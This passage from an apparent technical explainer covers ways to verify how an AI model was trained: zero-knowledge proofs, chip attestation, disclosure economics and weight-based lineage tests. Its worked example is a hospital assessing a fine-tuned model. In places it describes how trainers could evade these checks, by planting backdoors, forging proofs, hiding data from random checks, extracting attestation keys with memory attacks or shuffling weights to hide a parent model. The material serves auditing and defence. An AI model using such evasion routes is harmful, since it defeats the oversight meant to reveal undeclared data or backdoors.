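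Within a chosen step, the trainer proves that a random sample of the numbers in each large matrix calculation is correct. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, the chance that a sample of 4,605 misses all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰. If only 0.1% are wrong, the assessor needs a sample ten times as large for the same certainty. Proving every number in a step would take roughly 100,000 times as much work.

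The design also keeps the training method secret. The trainer commits to a private description of the model and the training step, and a public program checks the run against that description without revealing it. The trainer can also promise to keep total computation below a limit, or to keep the share of data flagged by a public filter below a certain level, and then prove that it kept the promise. The hospital could learn something about the training text from such a filter, but not whether the group had licensed the text.

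Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all of this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. For older methods, they quote an overhead of about 500,000 times the training computation, from a study by Baker and colleagues. At that rate, proving a one-month run would take the same machines about 40,000 years.

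The older estimate is for proving the whole run, while the lower one is for keeping records of the whole run and proving a small part of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget. Their example budget of $326,000 pays for proving 10 full steps and about 10,600 smaller checks.

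Random checks work well against large violations. If a trainer secretly used twice as much data as it declared, seven checks of the input data would expose it with 99% probability. But the checks could miss undeclared data used in only a few steps, as could Training Witnesses, the recording program described earlier. The design is therefore better suited to checking limits on computation than to detecting the kind of backdoor the hospital worries about.

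Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, until the middle of 2029, and listed 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass that reproduces a GPU's exact arithmetic. No one has done this for a language model, even one with a million weights. VeriLoRA and similar systems prove a version of the calculation with rounded numbers. If exact proofs are impossible, the design will have to change. Xia and colleagues cite the Peigné-Lefebvre paper under a later, more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

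Most of the 2 to 10% overhead comes from making the training repeatable down to the last bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this part on a 7-billion-weight model and eight GPUs, where it slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% depending on the length of the text. But very large runs often also split individual layers across several GPUs. When they tested this arrangement, the settings that gave repeatable results cut the speed of the links between GPUs by 64 to 89%. They expect custom software to solve this.

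An honest trainer could also fail a check by accident. The paper estimates that a run of this size would contain 100 to 1,000 random hardware errors, and a single error looks the same as tampering.

The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The choice of weights depends on the data, so the trainer cannot describe the exact calculation in advance. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models, are of this type. Like the method of Choi and colleagues, the design also does not cover reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can add both. For reinforcement learning, they suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks that fixed rules can score.

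### Proving a score instead of the training

The trainer can avoid most of this work by proving only how well the finished model performs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that does this. The assessor chooses a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer then commits to the weights. The assessor reveals the test texts only after that, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves its score without revealing the weights.

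The proof covers one forward pass through the model and no backward pass, so the time needed to produce it does not depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The assessor can check the proof in less than half a second. The trainer also has to commit to the weights once, which took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. At the rate they report, committing to 13 billion weights would take about half an hour.

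Liang and colleagues estimated these times by timing the main operations separately, using artificial numbers in tables of the right size, and adding up the results for each model. The times do not come from complete proofs of real models, so a full system might be slower. The proof also uses a rounded copy of the weights, and the assessor has to know the model's architecture.

A model's score can be indirect evidence of how it was trained. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's error on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. If the model scored well on medical texts chosen by the hospital, the group's claim to have trained on medical text would be more believable. But the score would be the same if the group had used stolen patient records.

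The method that Liang and colleagues call a proof of training certifies only the outcome. A trainer could copy the model, train it on undeclared data or plant a backdoor and still produce a valid proof. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the proof as a guarantee of the model's safety or origin.

The hospital has the weights and can calculate the scores itself, so it does not need this method. The method would be more useful to a customer of a hosted model, who cannot see the weights and wants to know that the host did not prepare a special version for the test.

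### Chips that sign a record of the training

Hardware attestation takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. The trainer runs the training in a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a digest of the software it loads and signs the digest with a key that the manufacturer built in, as *πCreds* (2026) explains. An assessor who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and learn which software ran, without seeing the data or the weights.

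In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for language models, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It covers training from scratch, fine-tuning and evaluation. The signed statement links digests of the input data, the operation and the resulting model. Training data are often too large for protected memory, and the program reads them from disk in random order, so a dishonest trainer could swap files during the run. To prevent this, the system hashes each record as it enters protected memory and combines the digests in a way that does not depend on their order.

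The system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. Xia and colleagues describe another fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate results and later repeats random parts of the computation in protected hardware. It slowed training by 11 to 36%. Both systems add far less running time than zero-knowledge proofs of the same work.

The assessor has to trust that Intel and NVIDIA designed their chips correctly and kept their keys safe. A hospital may accept that, but a government might not want to rely on American companies to verify an international agreement.

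Physical access to the machine also matters. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone places a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots to extract secrets. Both work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so a full fix requires new hardware. *πCreds* notes that attackers have extracted the signing key by tampering with memory. A trainer with that key could sign a false statement about any run.

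Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims. But a dishonest trainer that owns its machines can take all the time it needs to carry one out. Attestation is more convincing if the trainer rents the machines from a cloud company that keeps customers out of the building, though the assessor then has to trust the cloud company too.

Scale is another limit. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links between GPUs in the same system, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This makes *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) partly outdated, since it described attestation as suitable mainly for single-GPU tasks. But the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs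 in many machines, and protecting one machine does not by itself protect the cluster.

### When secrecy and cost are good reasons to refuse

Whether a trainer has a good excuse depends mostly on how large the run is and whether it has already happened. The table covers new runs, where the trainer can still choose its hardware and keep the necessary records.

| Type of training | Secrecy as a reason to refuse | Cost as a reason to refuse |
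|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning, up to 13 billion weights | Weak: both zero-knowledge proofs and attestation hide the data and weights | Weak for attestation and for short runs with zero-knowledge proofs; stronger for long runs |
| Full training on one machine | Weak if the assessor trusts the chip makers and whoever holds the machine | Weak for attestation; strong for zero-knowledge proofs, even with 10 million weights |
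| Large run on many machines, ordinary architecture | Strong: nobody has demonstrated a private proof at this scale | Strong today; the estimate of 2 to 10% is for an unbuilt design |
| Large run with mixture-of-experts or reinforcement learning | Strong | Strong: the main design does not cover these yet |

Training Witnesses gives trainers another inexpensive option for models of up to about 2 billion weights, if the assessor accepts its security assumptions. A trainer that refuses every kind of proof for a small or medium-sized run therefore cannot convincingly blame cost, though it can still object that a particular method would reveal its architecture or training procedure.

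Large developers have a better case for refusing a full proof, but that doesn't justify publishing nothing. Before a run, any trainer can publish a cryptographic commitment to its data, code and starting weights. This takes very little computation compared with the training, and if a random number is mixed in, the commitment reveals nothing about the contents. It proves little by itself, but it lets others detect changes to the records if the trainer later agrees to an inspection or better proof systems become available.

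If the hospital's group had made its model by adding a LoRA module to a public 7-billion-weight model, it could have rented a protected machine and produced a signed record for slightly more than the fine-tuning cost. The record would not cover the original training of the public model. If the group has already finished the run on ordinary machines, the cheapest way to get a signed record is to repeat the fine-tuning on a protected one and publish the new weights. Repeating it may take only hours for a small module, so the hospital can reasonably ask the group to do it.

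## What a missing proof says about a model

Suppose the hospital asks the group to repeat its fine-tuning on a protected machine, and the group declines. The hospital now lacks a proof of training, which we call a missing proof whatever the reason. Its staff may infer that the group has something to hide. Economists have studied this kind of inference since about 1980, usually for sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. They showed that buyers should assume the worst about a silent seller if proof is free and buyers know the seller has it, but few trainers of AI models meet both conditions.

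### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may say as little as it likes but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later and enforce a guarantee. If the seller guarantees at least six apples, buyers infer that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have guaranteed seven. They assume that a box with no guarantee is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

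The same reasoning applies to trainers. Suppose each model has a score from 0 to 1, equal to what it would be worth to an assessor who knew its whole history. Suppose also that scores are spread evenly over this range, that each trainer knows its own model's score and can prove it for free, and that assessors value a silent trainer's model at the average score of all silent trainers' models.

1. If nobody offers a proof, assessors value every model at 0.5. Trainers with models above 0.5 gain by proving their quality.
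2. Once they have done so, the silent models lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25. Trainers between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by proving theirs.
3. The silent models then average 0.125, and trainers between 0.125 and 0.25 come forward.

After ten rounds, only trainers whose models are below 0.001 remain silent. Economists call this unravelling. It also happens when the spread is uneven, because in any group whose members differ, some are better than the group's average and gain by leaving it. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith proves this for any continuous distribution. Trainers do not have to go through the rounds one by one, since each can work out the final outcome in advance.

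Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer suspects that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". Milgrom acknowledged that this requires a buyer who can check even a statement like "I have reported everything I know", but an assessor can rarely check such a statement from a trainer.

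Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to examine only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst item shown. An assessor who can check only part of a training run should therefore choose which part to check, rather than let the trainer choose.

### Proof that costs something

Jovanovic, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), and Robert Verrecchia, in a 1983 paper, studied sellers who must pay to disclose. Let the cost be *k*, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The best trainers still gain by paying it, so trainers above some threshold *T* offer a proof and those below it stay silent.

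A trainer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way. If it proves its quality, it gets *T* − *k*. If it stays silent, assessors value its model at the average of everything between 0 and *T*, which is *T*/2. Setting these equal gives

*T* − *k* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*k*

At a cost of 0.1, trainers with models below 0.2 stay silent, and those models average 0.1, so an assessor can still infer a good deal from silence. At a cost of 0.4, trainers with models below 0.8 stay silent, and those models average 0.4, which is close to the average of all models. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody offers a proof, and silence carries no information.

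The cost of a proof matters relative to what the trainer stands to gain. Suppose a proof costs $10,000. For a company that would earn a million dollars more from the best model than from the worst, *k* is 0.01. For a small firm with only $20,000 at stake, *k* is 0.5. A volunteer who gives a model away may earn nothing from a hospital's trust, so even a $140 proof would not be worth buying. Whether large developers face such obstacles depends on the size and type of the run, as shown in the previous section's table of excuses. For unpaid trainers, the small reward may explain their silence better than the price of the proof.

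The calculation also assumes that giving a proof costs every trainer the same amount. Trainers with the best methods may have the most to lose if competitors learn from the proof. Smith reports a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which another party may react to a firm's good news in a way that harms the firm. In some equilibria, firms disclose only moderate values, so the firms with the best and worst values stay silent.

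### Trainers with no evidence to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when competitors could not use it. In the model that economists took from his work, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

Many trainers are in the same position, since most older models cannot have a proof. Suppose that a share *q* of trainers has no evidence, that their models are as good on average as everyone else's, and that proof is free for the others. The silent models now come from two groups:

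- Trainers without evidence make up a share *q* of all trainers, and their models average 0.5.
- Trainers with evidence and a model below the threshold make up a share (1 − *q*)*T*, and their models average *T*/2.

Proof is free, so a trainer at the threshold is indifferent when its quality equals the average of all the silent models:

*T* = [ *q* × 0.5 + (1 − *q*)*T* × *T*/2 ] / [ *q* + (1 − *q*)*T* ]

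Multiplying both sides by the denominator, doubling, and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

(1 − *q*)*T*² + 2*qT* − *q* = 0

Its positive solution is (√*q* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), which simplifies to

*T* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

The threshold is also the average quality of the models whose trainers offer no proof, so the table shows how an assessor should value such a model.

| Trainers without evidence | Average quality of silent models |
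|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.49 |

If just one trainer in a hundred has no evidence, the value of a model whose trainer stays silent rises from 0 to 0.09. If nine in ten have no evidence, that value is close to the average model's 0.5, and an assessor learns almost nothing from silence. The value can never exceed 0.5, because the silent group contains only average and below-average trainers.

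These values also limit how harsh an assessor can reasonably be. Smith cites Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), who showed that no pattern of disclosure could make the value of silence lower than it is in this model. So if half of all trainers have no evidence, an assessor who puts the value of models whose trainers stay silent at 0.2 is making a mistake, whatever the other half do.

The result would be less favourable to silent trainers if poor record-keeping went together with poor training. A group that lost its data logs may also have been careless about where the data came from. The average for trainers without evidence would then be below 0.5, which would lower the value of silence. Nobody seems to have measured this link for AI models.

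### Costs that outsiders cannot see

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats both obstacles, the cost of disclosure and the lack of evidence, as one. In its model, each sender has its own cost of disclosure, which outsiders do not know. If everyone has the same cost, the model reduces to Jovanovic and Verrecchia's. If the cost is either zero or infinite, it reduces to Dye's, because having no evidence is like facing an infinite cost.

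They also give a formula for the threshold when a fixed cost is combined with missing evidence. If quality is spread evenly, the cost is 0.1, and half of all trainers have no evidence, the threshold is 0.52. Some trainers with better-than-average models would then stay silent, although neither the cost nor the missing evidence would cause that alone.

When the cost of proof varies at random between trainers, a model without a proof can be better than a model with one. Suppose half of all trainers can prove their model's quality for free and the other half face a cost of 0.4. If models without a proof are worth *P* on average, trainers with free proof stay silent when their model's quality is below *P*, and the others stay silent below *P* + 0.4. The average quality of the models without a proof equals *P* only when *P*² = 0.08, so *P* is about 0.28. A trainer with free proof would then prove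 a model of quality 0.3, while a trainer who faces the cost would stay silent about a model of quality 0.6. An assessor who compared only these two would wrongly rate the first model higher.

In this example, about 52% of trainers offer a proof. If they all faced the average cost of 0.2, 60% would. This fits a more general result by Bertomeu and colleagues: when costs are low or quality is very uncertain, greater uncertainty about costs makes disclosure less likely.

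Bertomeu and colleagues also show that full disclosure is possible even when disclosure has a cost, contrary to the common belief that any cost prevents it. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, the average value of those who stay silent can be so low that even senders with bad news pay to disclose it. This can't happen on the scale from 0 to 1, because no model can score below 0. But a model with a backdoor could harm a hospital far more than a good model could help it. Where assessors think such models are common, trainers might pay for proofs of even unimpressive training histories.

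Bertomeu and colleagues tested the theory by fitting it to earnings forecasts that company managers had published. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which the model with a single fixed cost cannot explain. The researchers estimated that costs were high on average and varied widely. Smith lists other reasons managers might publish bad news, such as wanting a reputation for candour or fearing lawsuits, so we cannot tell from the data how much of the pattern comes from varying costs.

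### Yes-or-no decisions

Buyers in the classic models can respond to every small difference in quality by paying or buying a little more, but the hospital will either adopt the AI model or not. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, show that full unravelling need not occur when the receiver has only a few possible actions, because good senders may not mind being grouped with worse ones if the receiver would say yes anyway.

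Suppose the hospital adopts any model with an expected quality of at least 0.4. If every trainer stays silent, the hospital expects the average quality, 0.5, and adopts whichever model it is considering. Silence is then not evidence against the model, because no trainer gains by offering a proof.

Now suppose the hospital requires 0.6. Every trainer whose model is at least 0.2 could make the same true but vague statement, "our model is at least 0.2". Models between 0.2 and 1 average 0.6, so a hospital that expects all these trainers to say this would accept the statement, and models between 0.2 and 0.6 would be accepted because better ones raise the average. The hospital can prevent this by interpreting every vague statement in the least favourable way, so that it treats "at least 0.2" as 0.2. Trainers with models above 0.6 would then have to prove that they meet the standard. In practice,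 the hospital should ask about a specific fact, such as whether the training text included patient records, and treat a general assurance as no answer.

### Delays and undated evidence

A trainer who has not yet produced a proof may still do so. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) studies a sender who receives one piece of evidence, at an unknown time, about something that can change between good and bad. This setting fits a hosted model that the provider keeps updating, or a trainer's current data practices, but not a fixed file of weights, whose history stays the same.

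If outsiders can verify the evidence's date, the sender discloses good evidence at once and withholds bad evidence until it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the present state. Silence therefore means that the sender has either no evidence or bad evidence. Without verifiable dates, a sender whom people already think well of may, if it is patient enough, hold good evidence for a while to present as fresh later. A sender that stays silent for a short time may therefore have a favourable audit.

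Dates help only if the sender thinks they are worth certifying. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), senders differ in the age of their information. Any positive cost of certification prevents full disclosure, because the difference in value between old and slightly older information shrinks towards zero as information ages. Only senders with fresh information certify its age. A host without a recent audit certificate may therefore simply have an old audit.

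### Whether people are sceptical enough

The theory describes what assessors should infer. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple laboratory game to test what people do infer. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another, the receiver, who then acted. The researchers also asked the players what they believed about each other.

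Senders revealed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure did not fully unravel. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback, so senders had good reason to withhold unfavourable information.

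Suppose proof is free, but lenient assessors value models without proof at 0.3. Every trainer whose model is worth less than 0.3 then withholds proof. The average worth of those models is 0.15, half what assessors assume, and the trainers have no reason to correct the error.

The hospital is likely to get even less feedback than people in a laboratory. It may choose a model once every few years and never find out whether the training text was licensed. However, the game left out the obstacles that real trainers face, and an assessor who tries to be more sceptical can easily overcorrect, so it helps to put numbers on the inference.

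### Calculating what silence implies for the hospital

Suppose that 10% of models like the group's were trained in a forbidden way, for example on stolen patient records. None of their trainers can prove otherwise. Of the trainers with clean models, a share *c* supplies a proof when asked. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that a silent trainer's model has a forbidden history:

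P(forbidden, given silence) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − *c*))

For example, if 100 of 1,000 models are forbidden and trainers supply proofs for half of the 900 clean ones, then 450 clean models and all 100 forbidden ones have no proof. The hospital has picked one of these 550 models, so the probability that it is forbidden is 100/550, or about 18%.

If only 5% of clean trainers supply a proof, the probability is 10.5%, barely above the 10% the hospital started with. It reaches 50% when about 89% of them do, and 69% when 95% do. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence against a model when more clean trainers supply proofs.

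At present *c* must be low for most kinds of model. Few models on Hugging Face carry even a digital signature, which is much easier to produce than a proof of training. If the hospital has no evidence other than the group's silence, it should keep its estimate near 10%.

An assessor cannot observe *c* directly, because it does not know which of the silent trainers have clean models. But a hosting platform could ask every trainer in a category for the same proof and count the replies. If no forbidden model gets a proof, all the trainers with forbidden models are among the silent, and the formula becomes 0.1 divided by the share of all trainers who stayed silent. If 45% of trainers send a valid proof, the probability that each of the others has a forbidden model is 0.1/0.55, which is again 18%.

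The 10% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If only 1% of comparable models had a forbidden history and 95% of clean trainers supplied a proof, a missing proof would raise the probability of a forbidden history to 17% instead of 69%.

### Forged proofs

Some trainers of forbidden models may manage to forge a proof that passes the check. Let their share be *f*. The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that the model is forbidden divided by the probability that it is clean. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9. After silence,

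new odds = old odds × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *c*)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how often trainers of forbidden models stay silent with how often trainers of clean models do. A ratio of 1 means silence gives no information. If no trainer forges a proof and 95% of clean trainers supply one, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. When a trainer supplies a proof, the ratio is *f*/*c*.

The table gives the probability of a forbidden history, starting from 10%.

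| Clean trainers who supply a proof | After silence, no forgeries | After silence, 20% of forbidden trainers forge a proof | After a proof, same rate of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 50% | 18% | 15% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 69% | 64% | 2.3% |

Forgery makes a missing proof somewhat less suspicious, because some trainers of forbidden models will supply a forged one. It has a larger effect on how the assessor should treat a proof that is supplied. In the top row, trainers of forbidden models are four times as likely to supply a proof as trainers of clean ones, so a model with a proof is more suspect than one without. This could happen if a proof is easy to forge, honest trainers rarely bother with it, and dishonest ones want to reassure buyers. An assessor should not reward a weak form of proof merely because few trainers offer it.

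The share *f* depends on how many dishonest trainers try to pass the check and how many of them succeed. If the check is Training Witnesses and 1% of updates are replayed, a trainer who hid undeclared data in ten updates would pass nine times out of ten. If a third of the dishonest trainers tried this, *f* would be 30%. The assessor should therefore require a proof that is likely to catch the violation they are worried about.

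### Four kinds of silence

The formula treats every missing proof alike, but trainers with clean models fail to provide proof more often for some reasons than for others. An assessor should find out why a proof is missing before choosing a likelihood ratio.

Often nobody has asked the trainer for a proof. Most trainers publish models without one because no buyer or platform expects it, and they would do so whether or not the training was clean. The likelihood ratio for a missing proof is then close to 1, and the assessor's next step is to ask for one. Grossman's seller labels the box without being asked, but only because buyers treat an unlabelled box as empty. If proofs became routine for some type of model, a missing proof would be informative even if nobody had asked for it.

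A trainer who cannot supply a proof may have kept no records, or may have altered a model whose original trainer never published any. The ratio is again near 1, unless bad record-keeping goes with bad training. But a trainer with damaging records can also claim to have none. A commitment published before the run removes that excuse, because it shows that the trainer had the data and code at the time. Publishing one takes very little effort, so for new models the assessor can apply the unravelling argument to the commitment and ask why the trainer did not make one. That would be unfair for models trained before anyone asked for commitments.

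Some trainers have the evidence and will not show it. Their refusal is more suspicious when they would lose little by showing it. A company that keeps its training method from competitors may have a clean model, and so may someone who publishes under an assumed name and fears that the records would identify them. These reasons become much weaker if the assessor offers a method that hides the sensitive part and pays for it. A trainer who still refuses resembles the silent trainers in the simple unravelling argument, where proof is free and the trainer is known to have the evidence. The hospital could test its group this way by offering to pay for the repeated run.

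Repeated refusals should count as separate evidence only if they have separate causes. If the hospital thinks one refusal doubles the odds, three independent refusals would multiply them by eight. But a trainer with a policy of ignoring outsiders will refuse every request for the same reason, so the hospital learns little from the refusals after the first.

Trainers who start to cooperate and then stop deserve the most suspicion. They had records and were willing to share some, so neither missing evidence nor a general policy of secrecy explains the change. They may have stopped because they learned which part the assessor would check. Suppose 60% of trainers with something to hide abandon a check, while 5% of clean trainers do so for lack of money or because their lawyers object. The likelihood ratio is then 12, which raises a 10% probability that a trainer is hiding something to 57%. These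 percentages are invented, and an assessor with experience of many checks should use its own. Training Witnesses is stricter and counts any abandoned run as a failure.

A trainer can also hand over a record with its early part missing. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) analyses this with the example of hedge funds, which trade privately for a period before they accept outside investors. Investors do not know when that period began, so a manager can cut off a bad start and show only recent returns. Investors remain sceptical however long the record is, because it might once have been longer. A transcript of fine-tuning has the same weakness if the trainer does not say where the starting weights came from. The chain of trust described earlier would fix this because it leads back to a random start.

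Penalties for hiding bad news can make silence reassuring. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies firms that risk a lawsuit if they fail to disclose bad news. The risk leads them to disclose less good news, because a firm that would be punished for hiding a problem can reassure investors by saying nothing. Similarly, a trainer's silence would give the hospital some reassurance if the trainer faced heavy damages for concealing stolen data, but not if the trainer were anonymous and nobody could sue.

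### Distrust as a default

An assessor who receives no proof can refuse to trust the trainer's claim and decide as if the trainer had never made it. The assessor can also conclude that the model is bad, which means raising the probability of a forbidden history well above its starting value. These responses are easy to confuse, but the hospital can refuse to believe that the text was licensed without believing that it was stolen.

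A missing proof can justify rejecting a model that is probably clean. If there is a 10.5% chance that the model was trained on stolen records, the odds that it is clean are about 8.5 to 1. A hospital should decline the model if using a tainted one would hurt it more than 8.5 times as much as using a clean one would help. A researcher who only wants to study the model on an isolated computer has much less to lose and could reasonably accept it.

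There are good arguments for distrusting unproved claims by default. Such distrust corrects for the leniency that Jin and colleagues found in their receivers, and it does not accuse anyone. It also gives trainers a reason to prepare a proof before the next run. If buyers treat proved and unproved claims alike, a trainer gains nothing by producing a proof, and *c* stays low.

The main objection to distrusting every model that lacks a proof of training is that almost every model would fail. Well-known companies rarely prove how they trained their models either, so a hospital that applied the rule evenly would have almost nothing to buy, and one that applied it only to unknown groups would be trusting reputation again. Relying on reputation may be defensible, but the hospital should admit that it is judging the company and has learned nothing about the training. Distrust by default also hurts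 volunteers and small groups most, because producing a proof is the greatest burden for them relative to what they gain.

Proofs can also be wasteful. In the economic models where a proof has a fixed cost, it helps one trainer only by lowering the value of what silent trainers sell. The average price stays the same, so trainers as a group lose whatever they spend on proofs. Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is best for society, and that a government should subsidise sales without disclosure. He warned that this seemed to depend on special features of his model, in particular that sellers could not misrepresent anything. Trainers can misrepresent what they sell, and an AI model with a backdoor may harm patients who had no part in the sale, so his conclusion applies poorly to the hospital.

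A much stronger step is to conclude by default that a silent trainer's model is bad. Buyers do this in the economic models of Grossman and Milgrom, and it gives every trainer with good evidence the greatest possible incentive to show it. The rule is also simple to apply and leaves little room for excuses. It will usually be right where nearly all clean trainers supply a proof and forgery is difficult.

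A rule that treats every model without a proof as bad would usually be wrong under present conditions. If 5% of clean trainers supply a proof, 855 of the 955 silent trainers in the example have clean models. Even if 95% do, 45 of the 145 silent trainers would be falsely accused. The rule would also give dishonest trainers more reason to forge proofs, because silence would no longer protect them. And an assessor who has already decided that a model is bad has little reason to run tests that might show it is clean.

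Jiang reports a result by Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) that covers a broad class of disclosure games. If senders tell the whole truth whenever doing so does not hurt them, the receiver (here, the assessor) does as well by interpreting each message sensibly as by announcing a strict rule for rewarding messages in advance and sticking to it. But the result takes the senders' evidence as given. A trainer decides before the run whether to keep checkpoints and publish a commitment, and a rule announced early enough can influence that decision. This is a reason to announce a rule for future models, whether through a purchasing policy or a legal presumption, but not to think worse of existing ones.

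For most models today, an assessor should therefore distrust the unproved claim by default. It should treat the missing proof as evidence that the model is bad only if it knows that the trainer has the records, it has offered to remove the costs of showing them, and it has seen comparable trainers accept such an offer. The hospital does not yet meet any of these conditions with its group. It should disregard the line about licensed medical text, keep its estimate of the probability of a forbidden history near 10%, and offer to pay for the repeated run. While it waits for an answer, it can examine the weights, which it has already downloaded.

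## Recovering a model's history without its trainer

The hospital can compare the downloaded weights with those of other models without the group's help. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so a small group probably started from somebody else's model. Traces of that earlier model usually survive further training, and lineage tests measure them.

Most of these tests begin with a null hypothesis, a precise statement that the suspect model and its possible parent are unrelated. The assessor then calculates a p-value, the probability that the two models would look at least this similar if the null hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.001 means that unrelated models would look this similar about once in a thousand tests. Tests define "unrelated" differently, so a low p-value does not establish the same thing in each.

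### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results feed into the next step. Reordering the units within a layer does not change the model's replies, as long as each unit keeps its connections. Units take on their roles by chance early in training, but fine-tuning changes each unit only a little and leaves it in place. Unit 5 of a fine-tuned model therefore still resembles unit 5 of its parent.

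Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. A program pairs the units of one model with those of the other to maximize total similarity, then calculates how well the positions of the paired units agree. For unrelated models, every pairing is equally likely. Five units can be ordered in 120 ways, so in a layer with only five units, all five would pair with their counterparts by chance once in 120 times. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, the p-value for a true parent can be too small for a computer to store.

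Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. One of these models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the original amount. To check for false alarms, the researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random weights, and the test gave no sign that the two were related.

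This comparison requires both sets of weights but no prompts. The p-value is valid whatever the suspect's trainer did, as long as the parent's training was ordinary. However, a trainer could hide the parent by shuffling the hidden units, which would defeat the test without changing the model's replies.

For that case, Zhu and colleagues pair the units twice, using two sets of weights that a trainer would have to shuffle together, and check whether the two pairings agree. This version no longer guarantees exact p-values, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked much like them. It still identified the parent when the researchers replaced any one of the suspect's 32 blocks and retrained that block from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and showed which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

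Under this definition, two models count as unrelated even if their trainers used the same data or one model learned from the other's replies. A negative result therefore does not rule out either possibility.

### Comparing the answers

If the weights are closed, the assessor can compare only what the models write. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and several control models known to be unrelated to the suspect. They record the first token of each reply and count how often the parent and each control match the suspect. The assessor concludes that the suspect derives from the parent only if the parent matches it significantly more often, in the statistical sense, than each control does.

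Suppose an assessor uses 200 prompts and three controls, and the suspect matches the parent on 120 prompts, or 60%. For each control, the assessor calculates

*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(2*m*(1 − *m*)/*T*)

where *a* is the share of matches with the parent, *b* is the share with the control, *m* is the average of the two, and *T* is the number of prompts. For a control that matches on 100 prompts, *z* is 0.10 divided by 0.0497, or about 2.0. A standard table converts this to a p-value of 0.022.

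| Control | Matches with the suspect | *z* | p-value | Highest p-value allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 (40%) | 4.0 | 0.00003 | 0.017 |
| B | 90 (45%) | 3.0 | 0.0013 | 0.025 |
| C | 100 (50%) | 2.0 | 0.022 | 0.05 |

The limits in the last column keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5%. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by three, the next below 0.05 divided by two, and the largest below 0.05. All three pass, so the assessor concludes that the suspect is unusually close to the parent. With 100 prompts and the same percentages, the p-value for control C would be about 0.08, and the test would be inconclusive.

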